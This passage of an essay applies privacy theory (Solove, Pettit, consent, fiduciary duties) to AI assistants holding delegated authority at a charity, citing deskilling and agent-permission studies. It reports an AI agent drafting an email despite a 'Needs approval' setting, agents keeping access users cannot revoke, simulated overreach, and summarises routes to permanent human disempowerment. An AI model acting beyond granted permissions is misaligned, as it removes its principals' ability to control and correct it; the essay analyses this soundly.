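Solove prefers the comparison with Kafka's *The Trial*. Officials tell Joseph K. that he is under arrest, can't tell him why, and leave. The court has a file on him that he isn't allowed to see. It questions him once and then seems to forget him, but he becomes obsessed with his case. He even hurries to reach his interrogation by nine, though nobody has given him a time. Solove concludes that an unequal relationship with a bureaucracy can damage people whatever its purposes, which may be "quite benign". The damage comes from thoughtless decisions and rigid routines that people can't see or answer.

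In *The Digital Person*, Solove adds that many organisations contribute to the problem, each by a small and innocuous step. Courts that look for one wrongdoer and one direct injury may therefore find neither.

The comparison had early critics. According to the Daily Princetonian (2001), Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, thought neither novel was a perfect analogy, and Stanley Corngold, who taught Kafka there, saw no parallel with events in *The Trial*. The novel also ends with K.'s execution, so the court does much more than neglect him. But Solove's main claim, that people can suffer from a process they can't see or answer, doesn't depend on the novel.

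Solove's argument applies quite well to the former employee whose letter of complaint the assistant marked as not urgent. She doesn't know that software read the letter, what label it chose, or whom she could ask. Nobody spied on her or meant her any harm. Applying the argument to an assistant takes a small inference, since Solove was writing about files, but files mattered to him largely because people based decisions on them.

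Solove and Hartzog (2024) observe that most privacy laws responded to this powerlessness by trying to give individuals control over their data. Such control would hardly help the former employee, who wants a hearing and isn't particularly looking to delete anything. The charity could resolve most of her complaint by telling her how it had handled the letter and letting her appeal to a person, even if the assistant kept all the authority it had been granted. Solove's argument is therefore a better guide to how an assistant should use its authority than to how much it should have.

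### Is it wrong to hold power and never use it?

Joseph K. suffers partly because he knows about the court, but a woman who has never heard of the company that merged her records knows of no reason to worry. Republican political philosophy (unrelated to the American party) offers an argument that also applies to her. Philip Pettit, its best-known modern defender, argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree when they are subject to *domination*, meaning that someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, whether or not they use it. His standard example is a slave whose kindly master never gives her an order. She lives much as she likes, but only because he lets her.

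Andrew Roberts applied this idea to information in his 2015 article *A Republican Account of the Value of Privacy*. People who lose their privacy may come under the power of whoever holds the information, even if the holder does nothing with it. On this view, a company that could sell the woman's file to a lender already dominates her.

But not every profile gives its holder this kind of power. A blackmailer could do little with a list of shoe sizes. If a regulator would catch and punish the sale of the woman's file, the company can't sell it at will. Whether the company dominates her depends on what it could do with the file and on who could stop it. The amount of data matters only because a fuller file usually gives the company more ways to interfere.

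A sceptic will say that unused power harms nobody, since a slave whose master never interferes lives as a free woman would. Unused power is also everywhere, since any neighbour could throw a brick through a window. The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer make the objection more carefully. They agree that the slave is less free, but they attribute this to the probability that her master will interfere, so a tiny probability means a tiny loss of freedom.

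Pettit replies that a slave could then make herself freer by flattering her master, because flattery makes him less likely to interfere. That seems perverse, since having to flatter him is part of what makes her condition so bad. Carter and Kramer can answer that she can no longer speak her mind and still be left alone. She is therefore less free on their account too, and they can explain why without appealing to unused power.

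Carter and Kramer seem to be right about flattery. The remaining republican argument is that the low risk depends on the master's goodwill, and the slave can do nothing if the master changes his mind. This is a good reason to put checks on the master, or on a company with a revealing file, before anything goes wrong, but a weaker reason to say that the company has already injured someone.

*Who's in Charge?* gives the example of a doctor who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what she understands about her illness. The paper counts this as potential disempowerment, which becomes actual only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers her own interests. A republican would also ask whether the patient could get a second opinion or change doctors.

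### The loyal steward

Suppose the assistant now pays the bills, approves suppliers, decides on leave and runs the office. Suppose too that it is perfectly loyal to the director. It does what she wants, answers her questions truthfully and stops when she tells it to.

The assistant's power probably doesn't wrong the director. Pettit discusses a man who gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and asks him to return it only at a day's notice. When the friend refuses to hand it over that evening, he interferes with the man's choice but doesn't dominate him, because the man set the terms and can change them. The director likewise sets the assistant's terms. The company that makes the assistant may have more power over her than the assistant does, because it could change the assistant's behaviour with an update, within any limits set by her contract and the law.

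The people she manages are less secure, and the assistant's loyalty to her can make their position worse. If she wanted to dismiss someone unfairly, a human office manager might object, delay or tell the trustees, while an assistant loyal only to her would draft the letter. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) describes this danger on the scale of a state. A government with obedient machines would no longer have to worry about soldiers refusing orders or workers striking, so a dictator could stay in power indefinitely. The trustees might therefore want the assistant to report some matters to them, however faithfully it serves the director.

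The director's own position changes if she can no longer check the assistant. It is loyal in this example, but she would have to take that on trust. If she can't replace it either, she is in much the same position as the slave with the kindly master. She gets what she wants only as long as the assistant, or the company behind it, keeps providing it.

In an interim draft, GideonF asks how people could permanently lose their influence over civilisation even if developers knew how to build powerful AI systems that shut down on request. The post sketches eight idealised routes. On one, people depend so heavily on AI systems that switching them off would be catastrophic, because the backups can no longer do the work. On another, organisations that ever overrule their AI lose out to those that never do, so the right to overrule it remains formal but goes unused. Organisations might all prefer to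 shut their systems down together, but each would gain by letting the others go first. People might also give up the off switch deliberately, because they have grown fond of the AI or fear that a colleague will use it at the wrong moment.

David Manheim objects in the comments that this overstates how much control people have now. Even a large majority of citizens in a democracy can't reliably get a company to turn off a data centre, and companies ignored laws long before AI. David Krueger, one of the project's mentors, largely accepts that the process may continue older trends, but notes that others expect a real change once human work is no longer needed. The director should likewise compare her position with the assistant to her position before it. She already relies on a bank she can't inspect, so the assistant makes her worse off only where she loses a choice she used to have.

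### Where authority differs from data

Several differences between data and authority affect which privacy arguments carry over.

**Copying.** A company can copy the woman's file without changing her own records. Ten other companies can then hold the file at once, and deleting one copy does little good. Authority can be shared, as when the director and the assistant can both pay bills, or exclusive, as when only the assistant can. A shared grant leaves the director's formal power intact, which weakens the comparison with gradual disempowerment. An exclusive grant strengthens the comparison because each one leaves her with less to decide. Even when authority is shared, one party's decision can rule out the other's. If the assistant declines an invitation, the director may not get another chance to accept it.

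**Visibility.** Solove's *The Digital Person* describes companies that collect data as inconspicuously as possible, including hundreds that the people concerned have never heard of. The director wrote her assistant's grants and can read them, so she is much better placed than Joseph K. This weakens Solove's argument as a complaint on her behalf, but not on behalf of the former employee, who has no more access to the list of grants than K. had to his file.

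**Strangers and known systems.** A person's data may be spread across many companies, most of which she has no relationship with. The director deals with one assistant, so she can question it, test it and complain to its maker. Long chains of separate companies, such as the one in KC and colleagues' insurance case, are therefore a less useful model for her situation. But having a single holder strengthens the aggregation argument. The woman's four records were fairly safe until a company merged them. The assistant's grants needed no merging, because the right to approve suppliers combined with the right to pay them as soon as the director granted it.

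A file on someone's illness usually does its worst damage when somebody else makes a decision based on it, as the lender did, which is why critics such as Bartow can ask where the injury is. The assistant can pay a fraudster itself, with no lender or other third party who could stop and think first. Harm from combined authority is therefore easier to show than harm from combined data. Proving that unused authority is harmful also matters less, because when the assistant does use it, the charity can point to the missing $180.

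### Taking a grant back

Authority can be revoked, unlike knowledge that someone has already gained from data. A director who regrets letting an AI assistant approve suppliers can withdraw that permission the same day, whereas a woman can't make an analyst forget that she is ill. The same difference applies to accumulated totals. A hospital's total epsilon, the differential privacy measure that limits the combined privacy loss from its data releases, can rise but never fall, while an assistant with thirty permissions could have none by the end of the day.

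The best reason to reject privacy as a model for authority is that people can revoke authority. Much of the case for caution about small disclosures is that people can't undo them once they learn what the pieces reveal together. The director could grant the assistant authority, watch what happens and withdraw it if it goes badly. If the bank limited the assistant to $8,000 a month and she found the fraud after two months, the charity would lose at most $16,000. That is a lot for a small charity, but she could limit the loss without foreseeing every dangerous combination.

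Revoking a permission doesn't undo what the assistant did with it. The charity may never recover its money, and the trustees have already met without hearing about the volunteers. The assistant's maker may also keep what the assistant read, which is an ordinary privacy problem. And the director may no longer be able to do the work herself. Some of the best evidence on how often people lose skills this way comes from doctors.

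### Doctors who had used AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how well doctors who regularly used such software performed without it. The data came from four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022, according to Reiss in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*.

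The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the study compared procedures done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after, a fall of six percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

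Fortune (2025) reported that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible. But the study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and it covered only a few months in one country. A seasonal change or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall. For example, HMP Global Learning Network reports that the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in people aged 60 or over as in younger people. The link with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways.

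The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, so the study doesn't show whether their skill would have returned once the software was gone. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing revocation. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers counted procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

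| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases, after accounting for differences between doctors but not between patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the software is removed. They also mention an earlier finding that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when they use such software, which could explain the Polish result. A habit of looking less widely might be fairly easy to reverse.

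The result is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the six got worse and the rest got better. The software hadn't improved their results, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose much. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

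Other studies suggest that doctors learn from working with AI. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection rates held up over three years, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues warn, however, that doctors may improve over such a long period anyway. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the work of six doctors and concluded that training with AI improved their later procedures.

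These doctors all kept doing colonoscopies, and the software only pointed things out to them. If the director hands over the budget completely, she stops practising, so she might lose more skill than they did. *Who's in Charge?* argues that losing a skill isn't always disempowering. Someone with GPS is no worse off for losing the ability to navigate by the stars, because she can still see her situation accurately and act on her values. This is reasonable while the GPS works. But if the director wants to be able to revoke a grant, even a dull skill matters when nobody else at the charity has it.

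### Would she know when to take it back?

Revocation is also of little use to someone who sees no reason for it. *Who's in Charge?* provides some evidence on this from ordinary conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, which employs two of the paper's four authors. The researchers used Claude models to screen and rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for any that could give people false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the assistant's, or lead them to act against their own values.

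Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

Signs of actual harm were less common in the ratings. In about one conversation in 5,600, someone seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote and regretted it immediately. A typical comment was "It wasn't me." These people knew something had gone wrong, but they couldn't unsend the message.

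In about one conversation in 2,100, someone had adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it, for example by ending a relationship over an imagined conspiracy. Most of these people still expressed the belief rather than regret. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, conversations with at least a moderate risk of disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than usual. Users could have stopped using the assistant at any time, but many seemed pleased with it.

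Because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, they couldn't tell whether people later changed their minds or managed without the assistant. They also studied only one company's assistant, and their software sometimes misclassified conversations. They think their figures probably understate actual harm, since people may regret something without telling the assistant. Few of these conversations resemble a charity's office work, so the rates don't apply to the director. But she too could be satisfied with an assistant that was serving her badly, especially if it writes the summaries she judges it by.

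She could learn more by switching the assistant off for a week each year. If nobody can find the insurance policy or explain the budget, she will know which of the permissions she has granted she couldn't easily take back, and she can turn the assistant on again while someone learns the job.

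## Consent item by item, and the duties proposed in its place

After a week without the assistant, the director may find that she depends on it more than she meant to. But she agreed to each of its permissions, and in privacy law that would usually settle the matter. Solove (2012), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, calls this approach *privacy self-management*. Lawmakers give people rights over their data and leave them to weigh the drawbacks and benefits of each disclosure. Once someone agrees, almost any collection, use or disclosure of the data becomes legitimate. In a passage that Schneier (2013) quotes in *The Problems with Managing Privacy by Asking and Giving Consent*, Solove describes the approach as an attempt to stay neutral about whether a practice is good or bad and to consider only whether people consented.

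### What nobody can know when they agree

Solove cites psychological evidence that people misjudge risks and favour immediate benefits, but his main objections don't depend on it. According to an early abstract in Public Citizen's *Solove Paper on Privacy Self-Management vs. Paternalism*, even well-informed and rational people couldn't manage their privacy properly, because of problems that include scale and aggregation.

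The problem of scale is that too many organisations collect data for anyone to deal with each of them. Solove, in *Murky Consent* (2024), cites a 2008 estimate that reading privacy notices would take about 201 hours a year, or five full working weeks. By 2018, the policies of the twenty most-used apps averaged almost 4,000 words, 58 percent more than in the earlier study. In *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets* (2023), Corren compares the work of reading policies with the burden that regulation puts on firms, and wants regulators to consider both in the same way.

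A rich person could hire someone to read the policies, but the hired reader would still face the problem of aggregation. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to tell a company her date of birth. If the company already holds a set of facts *T*, the harm her answer adds is *h*(*T* with the date) − *h*(*T*), the same expression that measured how much a grant could add to a set of rights. But she doesn't know *T*, what the company will buy next year, who will buy from it, or what later software will be able to infer.

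Solove's claim is about what anyone can know when they consent. A person who reads every line of the policy and one who clicks without looking lack the same information, because the policy doesn't contain it and some of it doesn't exist yet. If the careful reader assumed the worst about *T*, she would have to refuse nearly everything, because almost any fact might complete a revealing combination. Solove reports that after more than 25 years of studying privacy, he still can't confidently decide whether to use a smart doorbell.

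People often consent under uncertainty, as when a patient agrees to surgery without knowing whether it will go well. But her surgeon can tell her that, say, two in a hundred patients get an infection, and nobody can give people a comparable figure for the risk of disclosing their date of birth. If researchers kept good records of which combinations of data hurt people, they might someday be able to estimate that risk, so this obstacle to consent may be less permanent than Solove suggests.

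Other critics point to how people behave. *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2020) describes an experiment with two otherwise identical DVD shops. One charged a euro less but asked buyers for their date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked for their year of birth and favourite colour. Nearly everyone chose the cheaper shop, although 95 percent had said they were interested in protecting their personal information. Some commentators conclude from such studies that people don't value privacy much.

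Solove replies that the buyers were judging one risk in one shop, which shows little about how much they value privacy in general. He also considers resignation rational when people cannot manage their privacy. The buyers knew exactly how much they were saving but could not work out what they might lose. In the published version, Solove (2021) concludes that lawmakers should focus on how organisations use, keep and transfer data, instead of giving people more choices to manage.

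### When other people consent

Even a person who fully understood a disclosure might gain little by refusing it. *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) describes how the American retailer Target learned to predict pregnancy. Its analysts studied the purchases of customers who had joined its baby-shower registry, then searched for similar purchases by everyone else. Disclosures by a small group of pregnant women thus let Target identify likely pregnancies among women who had told it nothing.

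Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority". As the people who consent become a more representative sample, any one person's refusal protects them less. Mühlhoff's idea of predictive privacy starts from the same fact, but Barocas and Nissenbaum use it specifically to criticize consent. Better notices and simpler forms wouldn't help people like the woman Target identified, who had no form to refuse.

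They recommend looking at medical research, where researchers must persuade an ethics board that a study is worth its risks before asking a patient to consent. The board has ruled out the worst studies by the time she decides. They complain that in privacy law, consent and anonymity have been the only safeguards.

The argument about other people's consent only partly applies to authority. If the director refuses to let her assistant approve suppliers, her refusal works, whatever other charities have agreed to. But if she agrees, her agreement binds people who never gave theirs. The consenting minority is the director alone, and the majority is everybody who writes to the charity, works for it or sends it an invoice.

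### Murky consent and the charge of paternalism

Giving up on consent would also override choices people want to make. Some want an app to track their location, and others are happy to trade their data for free services. A regulator who overruled them because they hadn't thought hard enough would be treating them like children, and she would have to do it almost everywhere, since people rarely know enough about privacy to decide well. In 2013 Solove called this the *consent dilemma*, because consent usually isn't meaningful and the obvious alternative takes away people's freedom to choose. He still thinks respect for autonomy requires leaving people some room to make bad decisions.

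In 2024, Solove proposed keeping consent but giving it less legal force. He thinks efforts to make consent clearer can backfire. European websites now ask visitors to accept cookies, and people click to make the banner go away. The company then has a record of express consent, which may embolden it to do more with the data than it would have done with only a notice that nobody read.

He would have the law treat most privacy consent as *murky consent*, a weak and limited licence that people can revoke and courts can find invalid. A company relying on it would have four duties:

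- to ask in a way that suits the risk, without trickery;
- to stay within people's reasonable expectations;
- to put their interests before its own;
- to avoid unreasonable risk to them or to society.

For example, if customers wouldn't reasonably expect a company to train AI on their data, the company couldn't make this acceptable by adding a sentence to its privacy notice.

Somebody still has to decide which risks are unreasonable, so some paternalism remains. Solove accepts this, and points out that the law already lets people become firefighters but doesn't let them consent to flammable products. His proposal also has an advantage he doesn't spell out, which is that a court could judge a combination after the company has merged the woman's date of birth with her other records. Nobody can judge it when she gives the date, because *T* isn't yet known. One of the four remedies in Solove's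 summary of his 2013 article was to shift the law's attention to such later uses.

The paternalism objection is weaker for the charity. Trustees who overrule the director's decision to let software pay strangers aren't interfering with how she runs her own life, because the money belongs to the charity. The objection keeps its force when someone wants to delegate her own shopping, letters and savings to a private assistant and harms nobody else by doing so.

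### What people do when agents ask

Permission systems for AI agents also force a choice between asking too often and hardly asking at all. When Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, most relied on frequent requests for approval. The main alternative was to let a language model decide, with users told little about how it did so. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to give it in advance. The Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking, even though the tool was set to "Needs approval". Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool entirely.

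Their results also qualify the claim that a principal can always take a grant back. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, a session given access to a folder kept that access, and regained it if the user reopened the session. They found no way to revoke the access inside the app. Of the 21 research proposals they surveyed, only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission. The commercial products were generally better at this and may have changed since.

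One way to avoid repeated requests is to let users write rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's tasks and 7 went beyond them, including reading private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

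One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a language model approved some actions and referred the rest to the user, including all seven that went too far. Members of the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Asked about everything | Automated review | Users' own rules |
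|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Excessive actions approved when the user was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules were the least protected. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided everything (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules led to fewer requests but did not reliably save time.

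Most of the rules left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the assistant then asked, they usually agreed, and users approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Even for private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". "Never" would have blocked nothing useful there, but they couldn't have known that in advance, so keeping the choice open was reasonable. They then approved 74 percent of the requests to read private messages.

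The experiment doesn't show why people who had written rules approved more. They may have felt that the rules had already filtered out the worst requests, but Yan didn't test this. The four categories were broad, the day was a simulation with nothing at stake, and participants finished in about 11 minutes. Yan also added people to the group with rules after the initial random assignment, although the result was similar without them. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, so a principal's sense of control is poor evidence that she has it.

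These results support Solove's doubts about how well people handle individual requests. They don't test his argument about combinations, because Yan classed each action as necessary or excessive by itself. None of the seven was harmless alone but dangerous when combined with another, as the director's grants to approve suppliers and to pay them were. Someone who refused all seven could still miss such a pair.

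The US Video Privacy Protection Act once required a company to get a customer's consent each time it disclosed what she had watched. After lobbying by Netflix, Congress allowed a single consent to cover every video for up to two years. Solove cites the legal scholar William McGeveran's warning that people who consent so broadly may forget about the videos they would rather keep private. Asking each time might remind them, but the repeated requests would also tire them.

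### Where a principal is better placed

The director can read her own list of grants, so she knows *T*, which a person disclosing data almost never does. When she let the AI pay bills a year earlier, she couldn't have known that she would later want it to approve suppliers too. But she also made the second grant, so she had another chance to consider the two together.

Solove's argument that people can't know what their data will reveal once combined is therefore weaker when applied to authority, and the problem is easier to fix. A settings page could show the user the combined effect of two permissions, whereas no privacy notice could have shown the woman what her date of birth would reveal alongside other data.

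She loses much of this advantage if the assistant's powers change without her involvement. Requests to approve single actions are harder still to judge, because they arrive while she is doing something else, and few people reread a list of thirty grants before they click.

### Rules against combining

A regulator could require separate consent for combining data. In 2019 the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Facebook to stop merging its users' Facebook data with data from WhatsApp, Instagram and outside websites unless they voluntarily agreed. Facebook had made agreement a condition of having an account.

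In *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a competition authority may take breaches of data-protection law into account when deciding whether a dominant company has abused its position. Users can still validly consent to a dominant company's data processing, but they must be free to refuse processing that the service doesn't need without giving up the service. The company may have to offer them an equivalent version without that processing, if necessary for an appropriate fee.

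The EU's Digital Markets Act applies a similar rule to the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. A gatekeeper may not combine personal data from one of its main services with data from its other services, or from other companies, unless it has offered the user a specific choice and the user has consented. If the user refuses, the gatekeeper may not ask again for the same purpose within a year.

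In April 2025 the European Commission issued the first fine under this rule, €200 million against Meta. Meta had told European users to let it combine their data for personalised advertising or pay for a subscription. The Commission objected that users had no equivalent option that used less of their data. In December 2025 it announced that Meta would offer users a choice of less personalised advertising from January 2026. Enforcement has changed the choices users have, but Meta can still combine the data of those who agree.

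These rules deal with combination directly. The company needs permission to merge the files even if it has no plan to misuse them, and nobody has to show an injury first. But the act covers only a few very large companies, and it wouldn't help the cancer survivor in KC and colleagues' insurance case, whose chatbot and insurer never merged any records.

Applying these duties to AI systems would be new, since both the ruling and the act concern personal data. The provider, the company that supplies the assistant, would have to ask separately before activating two permissions that are dangerous together. The request would have to state the result, for example that the assistant could now pay anyone. A director who refused would keep the rest of the service, and the assistant couldn't raise the idea again for a year. The charity, which deploys the assistant, would decide who may answer such requests,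 and might require a trustee's answer as well as the director's.

This would address compositional harm, much as separation of duties does, but only for combinations that somebody has listed. It would also depend on people taking the requests seriously. Yan's participants approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that their own rules sent back to them, so a provider should make such requests rare. For the most dangerous pairs, the trustees could rule out the option before anyone asks the director, as an ethics board does.

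### Loyalty and care

Other scholars would regulate how companies that hold data behave, regardless of what people have agreed to. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the law professor Jack Balkin compares online companies to doctors and lawyers. Clients have to give these professionals sensitive information and can't easily check how it is used, so the law makes the professionals *fiduciaries*, who must act in their clients' interests. Balkin argues that many online companies are in a similar position and should have similar, though narrower, duties. Solove's 2004 book *The Digital Person* had already proposed fiduciary duties for companies that hold personal data, and loyalty is one of the four duties he attaches to murky consent.

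Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog develop this idea in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). They would forbid companies to process data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. A company that used a woman's records to find when she was most likely to overspend would be disloyal even if nobody else saw those records.

Lina Khan and David Pozen doubt that the companies Balkin has in mind could be loyal to users. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), they point out that American corporate directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders. A doctor may be tempted to order a needless test, but her income doesn't generally depend on working against her patients. A company that relies on targeted advertising gains from collecting more data about its users and holding their attention, so the conflict is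 constant. Khan and Pozen worry that calling such a company a fiduciary would make its business look respectable and distract lawmakers from changing it.

Balkin replies that company directors may pursue profit only within the law, so a legal duty to users would come first. That resolves the formal conflict, but a regulator would still have to watch a company that profits whenever it bends the rule. The objection is strongest against companies funded by advertising, and how far it applies to AI assistants depends on how their providers make money. A provider that took commissions from suppliers would have an obvious reason to steer the charity's orders. One that charged the charity's director a flat subscription would have less reason to do so, although it would still benefit if she handed over so much work that she couldn't leave.

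A duty of loyalty to the director would bar the provider from designing the assistant to seek grants for the provider's benefit, favour suppliers that pay the provider, or make permissions hard to withdraw. It would address these serious misuses better than another consent form would, but it wouldn't stop the payment to the fake printing firm. The assistant added the supplier and paid the invoice to help the director, and the provider gained nothing. The chatbot in the insurance case also acted loyally, by doing what its user had asked.

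A deployer may also have to serve people whose interests conflict. Michael and Roesner mention customer-service agents, which have to help many users without letting any of them set their own permissions. The charity's assistant is in a similar position when a former employee complains about the director. *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (Balkin, 2017) extends fiduciary duties to companies that use algorithms and AI agents. It adds a separate duty to the public not to create an "algorithmic nuisance", meaning not to make other people bear the harm from automated decisions. That duty would give the former employee a better claim than loyalty to the director would, though Balkin was concerned with how companies judge and influence people, not with how their systems accumulate authority.

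A duty of care is more useful than a duty of loyalty against compositional harm, because people can be loyal and still build something dangerous. Balkin includes care among a fiduciary's duties, and Solove's duty to avoid unreasonable risk is similar. For AI systems, the test would be whether a competent provider should have foreseen what an assistant could do with two permissions together. A provider with thousands of customers can find out which pairs have led to losses, while the director may encounter each pair only once. The provider could warn her about those pairs or disable the worst ones before supplying the assistant.

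But the provider may not know that the charity's treasurer approves whatever he receives, or that nobody else reads the bank statements. The charity has to check those things itself, and its director would have less reason to do so if the law made the provider responsible for all losses. If the charity were responsible for all of them, the provider could withhold what it had learned from other customers' losses.
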